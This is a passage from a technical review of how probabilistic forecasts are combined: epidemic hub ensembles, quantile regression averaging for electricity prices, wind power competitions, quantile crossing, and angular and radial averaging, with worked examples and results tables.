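Sherratt and colleagues scored each model separately for every country, target and horizon it covered. The hub's ensemble beat 83% of these scores for cases and 91% for deaths. Its typical relative WIS was 0.71, compared with 1.04 for the individual models, so a typical submission was slightly worse than repeating the latest count. For cases, the ensemble's relative WIS worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, while for deaths it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The hub used a mean for the first 20 weeks and a median for the rest of the year, so these figures show the value of combining forecasts but not which rule was better.

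To compare the rules, the researchers recalculated four ensembles for the whole year. They weighted teams by the inverse of their relative WIS. The table gives each ensemble's score divided by the baseline's, averaged over targets.

| | Mean | Weighted mean | Median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
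| Cases, 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The mean ensemble's results for deaths were worst at one week, which seems strange because forecasting is easiest then. A few extreme submissions could explain this. For example, an ensemble that scores 0.6 in 31 countries and 40 in a 32nd has an average score of 1.83. Weighting the models removed most of the problem, presumably because the models responsible had poor records and received less weight.

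The median had already removed that problem. Weighting it never improved the score at the precision reported, and made it worse in five of the eight rows. How the researchers calculated the weighted median may partly explain this. They used the Harrell–Davis estimator, which averages all the sorted values and gives the most weight to those near the middle. With five equally weighted teams, the highest value still gets about 6% of the weight, so an extreme submission can move the result. The comparison therefore changes both the teams' weights and the kind of median.

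In 2023, ECDC launched a successor, RespiCast, which covers influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), the RespiCast ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecast rounds over two winters. ECDC still lists the mean, the median and weighting as alternatives in its public explanation of ensembles.

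### Late data in the German respiratory hub

Germany's newer hub, RESPINOW, began live forecasting in autumn 2024. Its main targets are visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Reports of admissions reach the authorities late, so the first figure for a week contains only about 75% of the eventual total. As a result, the latest part of the curve seems to fall even when admissions are rising. If every team fits its model to that false decline, all the forecasts will be too low, and no way of averaging them can correct the error.

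The solution is a nowcast, an estimate of what the recent figures will be once all reports have arrived. If a week's first report contains 1,500 admissions and first reports are usually 75% complete, the nowcast is 2,000, with a margin of error based on the errors of past nowcasts. In *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) tested this approach for the hub on the 2023–24 season. They used a seasonal time-series model, a machine-learning method based on decision trees, and a neural network.

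Their system averages forecasts in two ways, first with a linear pool and then with a quantile mean. The nowcast supplies 39 possible versions of the recent past, each model makes a forecast from every version, and a linear pool merges each model's 39 forecasts. The pool suits this step because the versions are alternative accounts of what has already happened, and only one can be right. The researchers then combined the three models with a quantile mean. They ruled out a linear pool here because the hub would collect only seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%. Software could still rebuild the distributions from seven quantiles, though less reliably than from 23.

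They also tried quantile averaging instead of pooling for the 39 versions of the time-series model. It made little difference, probably because the versions differed little compared with the uncertainty about the coming weeks.

The quantile mean had the best average WIS at all four horizons, although most of its leads were not statistically significant. It was better calibrated than its members. In forecasts by age group, some models' 95% intervals covered only about 80% of outcomes, while the ensemble's reached 95%. On average, its intervals were as wide as its members', but they were usually centred closer to the outcome because the members' errors partly cancelled. The ensemble still underestimated admissions among younger adults when two of the three models did.

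The pilot was retrospective, and Wolffram and colleagues warn that knowledge of the season may have influenced their choices. The live results for 2024–25 appeared on 23 November 2026. In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, Schienle (2026) reports on eight models for the two main targets. Forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. The ensemble was among the best performers, but it did not consistently beat the individual models, which Schienle contrasts with earlier projects. (The German and Polish ensembles had not clearly beaten the best single models in autumn 2020 either.)

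The main difficulty was predicting the peak. Many models predicted a curve that was too flat and peaked too early, in late January instead of mid-February for hospital admissions. Any model that avoided this shared error had a chance to beat the ensemble.

### Few teams, similar teams and missing teams

A median protects better against faulty forecasts when more teams submit. With 15 teams, seven can submit nonsense and the median will still lie within the range of the other eight. With three teams, one faulty forecast can't push the median outside the range of the two good ones, but it can move it to either end of that range. If only two teams submit, the median is their mean, so one faulty forecast can shift it by any amount. The European COVID-19 hub never built an ensemble from fewer than three models.

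Small ensembles can still be useful. Only three outside models forecast cases in each Polish province in early 2021. Two weeks ahead, the mean ensemble had an average WIS of 1,061, the median ensemble 1,125 and the inverse-WIS ensemble 1,155, all better than the best single model's 1,305. In the German states, where more models took part, the median scored slightly better than the mean (1,028 against 1,044). The countries differed in other ways too, so the number of models may not explain the different rankings. Wolffram and colleagues cite a 2024 recommendation by Fox and colleagues to use four to seven models, beyond which the gains diminish quickly.

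The choice between mean and median matters less in ordinary weeks when teams are similar. Suppose all teams are equally accurate and their central forecasts have normally distributed errors. With three independent teams, the median's typical error is 16% larger than the mean's, and with 15 it is 23% larger. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, roughly what Dudley and Eisenberg found among US case models, the difference shrinks to 3% with three teams and 1% with 15. A hub with similar teams can therefore use the median to protect against outliers and lose very little accuracy in ordinary weeks.

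The median is a worse choice when a few teams run almost the same model. Suppose three such teams predict 100 cases, while two others predict 140 and 160. The median is 100 and the mean is 120. If the three similar teams counted as one, the median would be 140 and the mean 133. Inverse-WIS weights don't solve this, because they are based on each team's own score, so three good copies each get a large weight.

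Missing submissions change an ensemble even when no individual forecast changes, and this could matter about as much as the choice of combination rule. The German and Polish study provides an accidental test because it collected forecasts of both weekly and cumulative cases. One week ahead, the cumulative forecast is the weekly forecast plus a known total, so the two should have the same score. The ensembles' scores differed, and Bracher and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancies to differences in which models were included. For German cases in autumn 2020, the median ensemble's WIS was 14% higher for cumulative than for weekly cases, while the mean ensemble's WIS hardly changed. In Poland, the cumulative WIS was 9% lower for the mean ensemble and 2% lower for the median ensemble.

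A hub that weights teams by their past scores also has to decide how to treat missing forecasts. The German and Polish hub's worst-score rule penalized them, whereas the European hub used relative WIS, which did not directly penalize a team for skipping a difficult week. Neither method reduces the influence of a team's record on its weight when that record is short. A hub could do that by giving every team equal weight at first and gradually moving away from equal weights as scores accumulate.

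A team's own score also doesn't fully show how much it adds to an ensemble. The German and Polish organisers included one of their own simple time-series models in most ensembles. Its very wide intervals gave it a mediocre WIS but seem to have offset some of the other models' overconfidence. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) measure such contributions directly in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. They build ensembles from many subsets of the available models and estimate how much the score changes when a particular model is added.

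*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025) compares ensembles on simulated outbreaks and checks the results on Swedish COVID-19 data. An adaptive ensemble did best, with a median close behind. The ensemble's later error tended to be larger when the component forecasts varied more relative to their average. A linear pool automatically becomes wider when forecasts disagree, but the German and Polish hub and the European COVID-19 hub compared only rules that combine forecasts separately at each quantile level, so their results don't show whether a pool would have done better.

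## Electricity and wind forecasting: learning weights from long records

Trained weights gave epidemic hubs mixed results, partly because the hubs had few past outcomes to learn from. Electricity forecasters have far more. In a day-ahead market, traders bid today for power in each hour of tomorrow, and the market sets all 24 prices at once. This gives forecasters 8,760 outcomes a year, while a hub that gets one outcome a week for each state collects about 52 per state.

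A power company can run the same models every day for years and rerun them on old data. With the resulting record, forecasters can estimate a separate set of weights for each quantile level. They can also build quantile forecasts from models that each predict only a single number.

### Quantile regression averaging

Nowotarski and Weron (2013), in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, proposed the best-known method of this kind, now called quantile regression averaging (QRA). It starts from point forecasts, each of which is one predicted price. They used 12 statistical models of hourly prices in an area served by a New Jersey utility. To forecast the 0.95 quantile of tomorrow's price at 5 pm, the method works as follows:

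1. Collect all the models' past forecasts for 5 pm, together with the prices that followed.
2. Find the weights that would have turned those forecasts into the best 0.95 quantile, meaning the one with the lowest total pinball loss.
3. Apply these weights to the models' forecasts for tomorrow.
4. Repeat this for every other quantile level and hour, and refit all the weights the next day.

If $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_M$ are the point forecasts, the quantile at level $\tau$ is

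$$\hat q_\tau=\beta_{0,\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_{m,\tau}\,\hat y_m$$

The coefficients have the subscript $\tau$ because each level has its own regression. (The constant $\beta_{0,\tau}$ appears in Weron's later description of the method.) At level 0.95, minimizing the pinball loss gives coefficients that leave about 5% of past prices above the forecasts.

Suppose two models predict prices of 40 and 50. At level 0.05, the regression has a constant of −4 and weights of 0.6 and 0.3, which gives $-4+24+15=35$. At level 0.95, it has a constant of 3 and weights of 0.5 and 0.7, which gives $3+20+35=58$. The 90% interval therefore runs from 35 to 58. Neither model supplied any information about its own uncertainty, so the interval's width comes entirely from how far past prices fell from past forecasts.

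### How this differs from averaging quantile forecasts

QRA is easy to confuse with quantile averaging, which combines the teams' own 0.95 quantiles and needs no past data if the weights are equal. An average of two teams' quantiles always lies between them. QRA instead takes one number from each model and uses past outcomes to estimate the 0.95 quantile. Its weights need not sum to 1, so its quantiles can lie outside the range of the models' forecasts, as both limits do in the example.

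Nowotarski and Weron cite a good reason for not simply averaging the models' intervals, which is that an interval made by combining other intervals need not contain the outcome as often as it should. Expert panels and hubs ran into this problem too. QRA avoids it, at least on the training data, by fitting each quantile directly to past outcomes. Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices*, gives a different reason, that a weighted average of several variables' 95% quantiles is generally not the 95% quantile of their weighted average. This is true, but it is a weak objection to quantile averaging in a hub, where all the teams forecast the same variable.

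### Tests on prices and demand

In the New Jersey test, QRA had 224 past forecasts from every model for each hour of the day before it made its first interval. The test then ran for 114 days. Weron reports a second test, on the Nordic power exchange Nord Pool, with six models, four weeks of data for fitting the regressions and 26 weeks for testing. The table compares QRA with a simple autoregression, which predicts from recent prices, and with a more flexible semi-parametric version, which had the best intervals of any single model in New Jersey.

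| | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, simple autoregression | 70% | 96% | 21.3 |
| New Jersey, semi-parametric model | 57% | 94% | 20.7 |
| New Jersey, plain average of 12 forecasts | 59% | 94% | 25.7 |
| New Jersey, QRA | 54% | 92% | 21.1 |
| Nord Pool, simple autoregression | 78% | 98% | 11.1 |
| Nord Pool, semi-parametric model | 62% | 96% | 9.3 |
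| Nord Pool, QRA | 50% | 89% | 6.8 |

QRA's coverage was closest to the target in both markets. In New Jersey, its intervals were no narrower than the semi-parametric model's, and every method's intervals were too wide. Nowotarski and Weron suggest this was because prices were calmer during the test than before it, so even here past prices were an imperfect guide to later ones. The Nord Pool result is more impressive because QRA's 90% intervals were 27% narrower than the semi-parametric model's and still had nearly the right coverage.

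The third row shows the plain average of the 12 point forecasts, with intervals based on that average's past errors. These intervals were wider than those of the semi-parametric model alone, and the 90% intervals for the hours from 11 to 16 contained every outcome. Combining the models helped only when the regression estimated separate weights for each quantile.

Weron also describes a test on electricity demand, with eight "sister" models that share one structure but differ in some of their variables and training data. QRA's average pinball loss was 2.85, compared with 3.00 for the best single model and 3.19 for a benchmark that took its quantiles directly from the spread of the eight forecasts. The benchmark's 90% intervals were much worse than QRA's, with an interval score of 94 against 56 (lower is better for both measures). Models this similar make similar errors, so the spread of their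 forecasts is a poor measure of how wrong they might all be.

### The 2014 energy competition

QRA became well known through the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014, which had tracks for demand, prices, wind and solar power. The competition attracted 581 participants from 61 countries, according to *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (2016). In the price track, 287 contestants had to submit 99 quantiles for every hour of the next day.

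A Polish team came second with an extension of QRA. *A hybrid model for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electricity price forecasting* (Maciejowska and Nowotarski, 2016) describes its four parts: point forecasting, pre-filtering, quantile regression and post-processing. The placing is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the quantile regression step contributed.

Some accounts credit QRA with first place too, including Weron's slides, which do so in brackets, but the winners don't name it among their methods. Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec (2016), in *Additive models and robust aggregation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load*, report first place in both the demand and the price tracks. Their slides, *Probabilistic load and price forecasting* (2015), present a two-step method that first predicts the average with smooth curves and then applies quantile regression to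 the result. For prices, they also combined many models with weights that changed as new errors came in. Their methods are closely related to QRA because they use quantile regression and learned combinations.

### Combining quantile forecasts of Swedish wind power

A competition at the 2020 European Energy Markets conference, EEM20, was closer to a hub's problem. Contestants forecast hourly wind power one day ahead in Sweden's four electricity price regions, at nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. They started with one year of data. The competition had six rounds of two months each, and the organisers released the actual output after every round. The final score was the average pinball loss over a contestant's five best rounds.

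Browell, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Quantile Combination for the EEM20 Wind Power Forecasting Competition*, built two models that each produced all nine quantiles. One used boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the others. The other fitted smooth curves to the same kind of weather data. The smooth model was better towards the tails and the trees were better in the middle, so a single weight for each model would have wasted part of what each did well. They therefore gave each quantile level its own weight:

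$$\hat q_\tau=w_\tau\,\hat q_\tau^{\text{trees}}+(1-w_\tau)\,\hat q_\tau^{\text{smooth}}$$

This method needs 36 weights, one for each combination of four regions and nine quantile levels. To choose them, the team split the training data into three parts, forecast each part with models fitted to the other two, and tried a grid of values for each weight. It kept the values with the lowest pinball loss.

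The combination consistently beat both of its models in every region, though Browell and colleagues don't quantify the average gain. They finished second with a score of 47.9, between the winner's 44.9 and the third team's 51.5. They then combined their forecasts with the winner's, which would have lowered the score to 44.4, only 1% better than the winner alone. Without the second round, this combination would have been very slightly worse than the winner.

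Correcting the data made a larger difference than that last combination. Sweden was building wind farms throughout the period, and the competition's list often showed farms at full capacity before they were producing at that level. In one region, the team's corrections lowered the assumed capacity by 5% on average and cut the pinball loss by 10%.

### When separate weights put quantiles out of order

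Giving each model a separate weight at each quantile level can put the combined quantiles out of order, which can't happen with a single positive weight per model.

| | Level 0.8 | Level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 110 |
| Model B | 140 | 160 |
| Weight on A | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Weight on B | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Combined forecast | 132 | 125 |

The combined forecast gives an 80% chance of at most 132 megawatts and a 90% chance of at most 125, which is impossible. This problem, called quantile crossing, tends to happen when the weights change sharply between neighbouring quantile levels, as they easily can when each level has only a few informative outcomes.

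The simplest repair is to sort the values, which gives 125 at level 0.8 and 132 at level 0.9. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, prove that sorting never makes WIS worse, and that it improves WIS whenever there was a crossing to repair. The reason is easiest to see if one writes the pinball loss as

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\max(q-y,0)-\tau\,(q-y)$$

Suppose the value at the lower level $\tau$ is $a$ and the value at the higher level $\tau'$ is $b$, with $a>b$. Swapping them leaves the sum of the two "max" terms unchanged, but the other terms reduce the total loss by $(\tau'-\tau)(a-b)$. In the example, the reduction is $0.1\times7=0.7$, however much the wind farm produces.

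The guarantee applies to the total loss over all levels, not to each level. If output is 130, sorting raises the loss at level 0.8 from 0.4 to 4.0 and lowers the loss at level 0.9 from 4.5 to 0.2. This is why Kim and colleagues, who wanted to do well on many scores at once, avoided sorting.

Another repair puts the values in order while moving them as little as possible, measured by squared distance. Here it sets both quantiles to 128.5, and the same guarantee holds. A third method starts at the median and works outwards. On the way up, it raises any value that is lower than the one before it to match, and on the way down, it lowers any value that is higher. Here it would set both quantiles to 132. This method is very fast for large neural networks, but it can make the forecast worse. If output is 120, the total loss rises from 2.9 to 3.6.

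Forecasters can also discourage crossing while they fit the weights. Fakoor and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the size of each crossing, so weights that produced 132 and 125 would incur a penalty for the 7 megawatts between them. The penalty doesn't rule out crossings in new forecasts, so they still sort the values at the end. Crossing usually accounts for a small part of a forecast's error, and all the repairs they tried improved WIS only a little.

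### How flexible should the weights be?

Fakoor and colleagues compare three levels of detail in the weights. A coarse combination gives each model one weight, and a medium one gives each model a separate weight at each quantile level. A fine combination can use all the quantiles from every model to estimate each combined quantile. For example, if one model's median is always too low, a fine combination can use that model's 0.6 quantile to help estimate the median.

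Coarse weights generally make the combined tails thinner than those of the model with the thickest tails. Separate weights for each level remove this restriction but require many more weights. Fakoor and colleagues combined six models at 99 levels, which requires six coarse weights, 594 medium ones or 58,806 fine ones. A hub with 20 teams and 23 levels would need 20, 460 or 10,580 weights.

Each version can also be global, with the same weights for every forecast, or local, with weights that depend on the circumstances. A local combination could give more weight to one wind model in storms and to another in calm weather. Fakoor and colleagues use a neural network to choose the local weights from the input data. Ray and colleagues suggested using different weights when COVID-19 cases are rising and when they are falling.

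The researchers randomly split each of 34 public data sets five times into 72% for training, 18% for tuning and 10% for testing. More flexible weights generally gave a lower WIS, and the combination with local, fine weights did best overall. Its advantage was largest where the inputs explained most of the variation in the outcome. A method labelled QRA did not beat it on any data set, and on some had a WIS up to 50% higher. This QRA takes quantile forecasts as inputs, unlike Nowotarski and Weron's original. The 50% difference is not the gain from local weights alone, because the best method also had fine weights and used a neural network to fit its weights.

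These results are limited evidence about forecasting, because in a random split the test cases resemble the training cases. A forecaster, however, trains on the past and is tested on a future that may be different. Fakoor and colleagues also point out that simple combinations can compete with complex ones on hard problems, where the inputs explain little. Predicting case numbers four weeks ahead is such a problem.

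A long record also lets forecasters correct the width of the combined intervals. In conformal calibration, they hold back some past cases and check how far the outcomes fell outside the forecast limits. If 95% of those outcomes were no more than 4 units above the upper limit of the 90% interval, they raise that limit by 4. Fakoor and colleagues' corrected 80% intervals covered at least 80% of outcomes on every data set, and no other method they compared did so. The correction typically lengthened the intervals by up to 30%. The coverage guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is not true when an epidemic enters a new phase.

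### Learned weights in forecasting software

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) tests learned weights on time series. It compares 33 ways to combine 11 models on 50 data sets, with about 90,000 series on subjects such as electricity use, traffic and sales. The study used AutoGluon, software that fits many forecasting models automatically. For each data set, AutoGluon hid the most recent stretch, fitted every model to the earlier data, and recorded each model's forecasts for the hidden part. It did this for five successive stretches and learned the weights from the resulting record. Machine-learning researchers call this stacking.

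The table gives each method's average quantile loss at levels 0.1 to 0.9, relative to the quantile median, and its typical training time.

| | Loss relative to median | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile median | 1.000 | 1 second |
| Single model with the best record | 1.001 | 2 seconds |
| Weights based on each model's past score | 0.963 | 2 seconds |
| One model added at a time while the loss falls | 0.952 | 11 seconds |
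| Linear weights per model and level | 0.947 | 11 seconds |
| Nonlinear combination | 1.011 | 27 seconds |
| Combination of 14 combinations | 0.945 | 12 minutes |

The best linear method was the medium version, which has a weight for each model and quantile level and uses the same weights for every series and horizon. It reduced the loss by 5%. Bosch and colleagues picked it from 18 linear methods after seeing the test results, so a user who had to choose one in advance might gain a little less. Its advantage over the median shrank to 2% when the five strongest models were removed.

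The nonlinear methods can learn more complicated rules, but the best of them did slightly worse than the median on average. The method in the last row combines the outputs of 14 combination methods, including the median and some of the nonlinear methods. It was the most accurate on 20 of the 50 data sets, but on average it barely improved on the linear weights and took about 65 times as long to train.

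Bosch and colleagues treat these results as evidence against the forecast combination puzzle. Their case is good where software can create a training record on demand. Two of the 50 data sets contain weekly disease counts, but their shortest series had 211 and 102 weeks, whereas a new epidemic starts with no data.

### Why the methods transfer poorly to a new epidemic

The effect of a short record is clearest in the tails. In a year of hourly prices, the outcome exceeds a well-calibrated 0.95 quantile about 438 times and a 0.99 quantile about 88 times. In a 12-week training window of weekly outcomes for one state, the expected counts are 0.6 and 0.12. A hub that fits separate weights for the 0.99 quantile on such a window will usually have no outcomes above that quantile to learn from.

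Combining the records of 50 states gives 600 outcomes, of which about 30 should lie above the 0.95 quantile. But a new wave reaches many states in the same weeks, so those 30 misses may all come from one event that every team failed to predict. Hourly electricity prices have this problem too, because the market sets a whole day's prices together, but a year still contains 365 separate auctions.

This may help explain why separate weights for each quantile level failed on Ray and colleagues' short training windows but did well in Kim and colleagues' 127-week test on national hospital admissions. The two studies forecast different targets, so record length may not be the whole reason.

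A day-ahead electricity price is final once the market sets it, but the first counts in an epidemic are incomplete and get revised later. Weights trained on those first counts can favour the wrong teams, even when the record is long. A hub can wait for the revised counts, but then it has to leave out the most recent weeks, which matter most when an epidemic is changing quickly.

Hubs also have trouble learning weights because their teams change. A regression with 12 inputs needs all 12 every time, so a hub would have to fill the gap or refit the weights whenever a team missed a week. New teams and revised models further shorten the usable record. A power company controls all of its models, so when it changes one, it can recalculate several years of forecasts overnight and fit new weights in the morning.

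Hubs could copy part of this by asking teams for their code as well as their forecasts. They would then need to run the code on the data as it stood each week, before corrections. Even then, the record would overstate the accuracy of models written by teams that had already seen the earlier waves.

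## Angular and radial averaging: rules between the two averages

A hub with a short record can't estimate hundreds of weights, but it might be able to estimate one number. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, James Taylor and Xiaochun Meng propose a rule with a single adjustable number. Quantile averaging and the linear pool are the two ends of a range, and the hub uses past data to choose where in that range the combined forecast should be.

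### Averaging along a sloping line

Quantile averaging works along horizontal lines on a graph of the teams' CDFs, and the linear pool works along vertical ones. Angular averaging uses parallel lines that slope downwards at an angle $\theta$ to the horizontal. Each line has the equation

$$y=-\tan\theta\,(x-c)$$

and crosses every team's CDF exactly once. If it meets team $i$'s curve at $x_i(c)$, the combined curve passes through the average of the crossing points:

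$$F_\theta\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i(c)\Big)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F_i\big(x_i(c)\big)$$

Changing $c$ moves the line sideways and traces out the whole curve. At 0° the result is the quantile average, and at 90° it is the linear pool. The lines can't slope upwards, because such a line could cross the same CDF several times.

The angle of a line depends on how the graph's axes are scaled, and probabilities run from 0 to 1 while cases can run into the thousands. Taylor and Meng rescale the horizontal axis so that the range of the forecasts has length 1. If the axis runs from 75 to 135 for the two normal forecasts with means of 100 and 120 cases, a 45° line falls from 1 to 0 over 60 cases. The line through team A's median, at 100 cases and probability 0.5, reaches team B's curve at 116.3 cases, where B's CDF is 0.23. The midpoint is 108.1 cases and 0.36, so the combined forecast gives a 36%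 chance of at most 108.1 cases. Repeating this for the other lines gives the middle column below.

| | Quantile average | Angular average, 45° | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 7.5 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| 90% interval | 98 to 122 | 90 to 125 | 87 to 127 |
| Chance of 105 to 115 cases | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Chance of more than 125 cases | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.2% |

The angular average has nearly as much probability in the middle as the quantile average, but much longer tails. Far out in a tail, the teams' CDFs differ little in height, so a 45° line between them moves only 0.6 cases sideways for a gap of 0.01, and the averaging is almost vertical. Nearer the middle, a 45° line moves 16 cases sideways, so the averaging is much closer to horizontal.

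All three forecasts have a mean of 110, and Taylor and Meng prove that the mean is the same at every angle. They also prove that the angular average always has a smaller variance than the linear pool. Their proof that it has a larger variance than the quantile average covers only forecasts with the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same width. It doesn't apply here, where the standard deviations are 10 and 5, but direct calculation gives the same order. The angular average's CRPS is never worse than the average of the teams' CRPS values, as is true of the two plain averages.

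### Deaths, economic surveys and electricity prices

To fit the angle, Taylor and Meng try every whole degree from 0 to 90 and keep the one that would have scored best on past forecasts. Their main test uses the US COVID-19 hub's forecasts of weekly deaths from 84 forecast dates between June 2020 and January 2022. It covers 52 series, one each for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the whole country. They use the first ten weeks only for fitting, then refit the angle for each series every week.

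The table gives the average WIS over the remaining 74 weeks. National deaths dominate that average, so the middle column shows the typical improvement over the linear pool, calculated from a geometric mean that weights every series equally.

| | Average WIS, all series | Typical improvement over pool | WIS, national deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 55.5 | −5.0% | 897 |
| Linear pool | 52.6 | 0 | 949 |
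| Angular average, fitted angle | 51.5 | 0.8% | 903 |
| Angular average, fixed at 67.5° | 51.9 | 1.4% | 899 |
| Quantile median | 51.5 | 1.9% | 914 |
| Linear pool without the most extreme teams | 50.7 | 2.8% | 896 |
| Linear pool, inverse-score weights | 50.5 | 2.0% | 885 |
| Angular average, inverse-score weights | 49.4 | 2.7% | 839 |

The fitted angular average beat both plain averages on the average score, by 2% and 7%. But it did no better than the median, which has no angle to fit, and did slightly worse when measured by the typical improvement. Removing the teams with the highest and lowest means before pooling worked better still, although the share of teams to remove also had to be fitted. For forecasts of deaths, handling outlying teams seems to have mattered more than the direction of averaging.

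Fitting the angle gives some protection against choosing the wrong plain average. The linear pool was worse than the quantile average for national deaths but better for most states, and the angular average performed close to the better one in both cases. A simpler rule that switches to whichever plain average has performed better did slightly worse than the linear pool on the typical measure.

The gains were smaller in the other two tests. Across five series from the US and European surveys of professional forecasters, the average CRPS (multiplied by 100) was 48.7 for angular averaging, 48.8 for the pool and 49.3 for quantile averaging. For European growth and inflation, the best angle was almost always 90°, which makes angular averaging identical to the pool. In these data, which run to 2023, the quantile average still beat the pool for US inflation but no longer for US growth. This weakens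 the earlier evidence from Lichtendahl and colleagues for quantile averaging.

Electricity prices gave the clearest result because the record was longest. Taylor and Meng combined forecasts of Nord Pool prices for each hour of the day and tested them over four years. When they combined three models, angular averaging improved on the pool by only 0.6%, but this was statistically significant for 16 of the 24 hours, and the method was never significantly worse. Weighting the models by their past scores improved the pool by 3.9%, so weighting is the better choice for a forecaster with years of data and time for only one refinement.

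### Letting the slope vary

A single angle treats both tails alike, but in the deaths data, which of the two plain averages was better often depended on the quantile level. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng compared the two averages at each level and found that the pattern varied by state. In Kentucky, quantile averaging was better at the low levels and the pool was better at the high ones. In Utah, quantile averaging was better in both tails and the pool was better in between, while the reverse was true in Arkansas.

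Their method, radial averaging, replaces the parallel lines with rays from a fixed point, called a focal point. If the focal point is at the bottom right of the graph of the two normal forecasts, at 140 cases and probability 0, the rays to the lower tails are almost flat and the rays to the upper tails are almost upright. The 90% interval then runs from 98 to 126 cases. Its lower limit is the same as the quantile average's, and its upper limit is close to the pool's. The chance of more than 125 cases is 6.4%. A focal point at the top left would do the opposite. Two focal points allow the slope to change direction once more, and three allow all the patterns the researchers saw in the states.

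The rays must not cross one another in the region between the teams' curves, or the combined curve might fall as the number of cases rises. Yu and colleagues show that keeping the crossings out of this region guarantees a valid CDF. They also show that, with suitable focal points, the radial average can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the pool, for example when the teams agree on the centre and disagree about the width.

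The three-point version has few parameters because choosing one point fixes the other two. The researchers tried a grid of up to 121 positions for that point and kept the one with the best past WIS. They used the same 52 series as the angular study, with the first 42 weeks for the initial fit and the last 42 for testing.

| | Average WIS, all series | Typical improvement over pool | Average width of 95% interval |
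|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 43.7 | −4.5% | 377 |
| Linear pool | 44.1 | 0 | 706 |
| Angular average | 42.4 | 2.2% | 492 |
| Radial average | 41.9 | 4.0% | 369 |

Radial averaging had the best overall score, 5% lower than the pool's and 4% lower than the quantile average's. As intended, it was among the best methods at low quantile levels, close to the pool in the upper middle, and close to the quantile average in the upper tail. For national deaths, though, the plain quantile average scored better, at 682 against 693 for radial averaging.

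Yu and colleagues did not test the median. In the angular study, the median had a slightly larger typical improvement than the fitted angular average, so radial averaging may beat angular averaging without beating the median. The two tables can't be compared directly because their test periods differ. Radial averaging did badly in a few states because one team submitted extreme forecasts in two separate weeks. The researchers suggest removing outlying teams first, which seems sensible given how well that worked with the pool.

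Both studies also fitted the angles and focal points to deaths as recorded on 15 January 2022, after revisions that a hub could not have seen at the time. This gives the fitted rules a small unfair advantage over the plain averages and the median.

### A shift and a scale factor

One can also adjust a quantile average without changing the direction. Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026), in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, add two numbers to it, a shift $a$ and a scale factor $b$:

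$$Q(\tau)=a+b\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $a=0$ and $b=1$ this is the plain quantile average. A scale factor above 1 widens the forecast but also multiplies the centre, so the shift has to move the centre back. In the two-normal example, $b=1.3$ and $a=-33$ leave the mean at 110 and raise the standard deviation from 7.5 to 9.75. The 90% interval becomes 94 to 126. If past forecasts had been three cases too low on average, a shift of −30 instead of −33 would also correct that bias.

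The researchers tested this on deep ensembles, which consist of many versions of one neural network. Training involves chance, such as random starting values, so repeated training on the same data produces somewhat different forecasts. The researchers compared the linear pool with four quantile averages: plain, with a shift, with a scale factor, and with both. The test covered 12 data sets, including wind speeds and the strength of concrete, with three kinds of network output and seven ways of generating the ensemble. They fitted $a$ and $b$ by minimizing the CRPS on data held back from training.

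The quantile averages frequently beat the pool, and the version with both corrections was most often the best. As in the expert panels, the ranking depended on calibration. Quantile averaging was better when the individual networks were calibrated or underconfident, and the pool did well when they were overconfident. For example, the networks were overconfident on a set of only 506 Boston house prices, and the pool was best there for two of the three kinds of output. Over all the tests, the pool tended to finish either first or last.

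*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022), an earlier version of the study, measures these differences in one simulation where the best possible forecast is known. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap between a typical network and that ideal, while the pool closed at most 2.5%. The networks were already well calibrated, and the plain quantile average beat the versions with fitted corrections. But on German wind gusts the corrections helped, and the pool improved the CRPS of a typical network by at most 1.6%.

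The wind data also show how a correction can go wrong. Average gusts were somewhat stronger in the fitting data than in the test data, and the two versions with a fitted shift had the largest biases, although they still had the best overall scores.

### Why repeated networks are a special case

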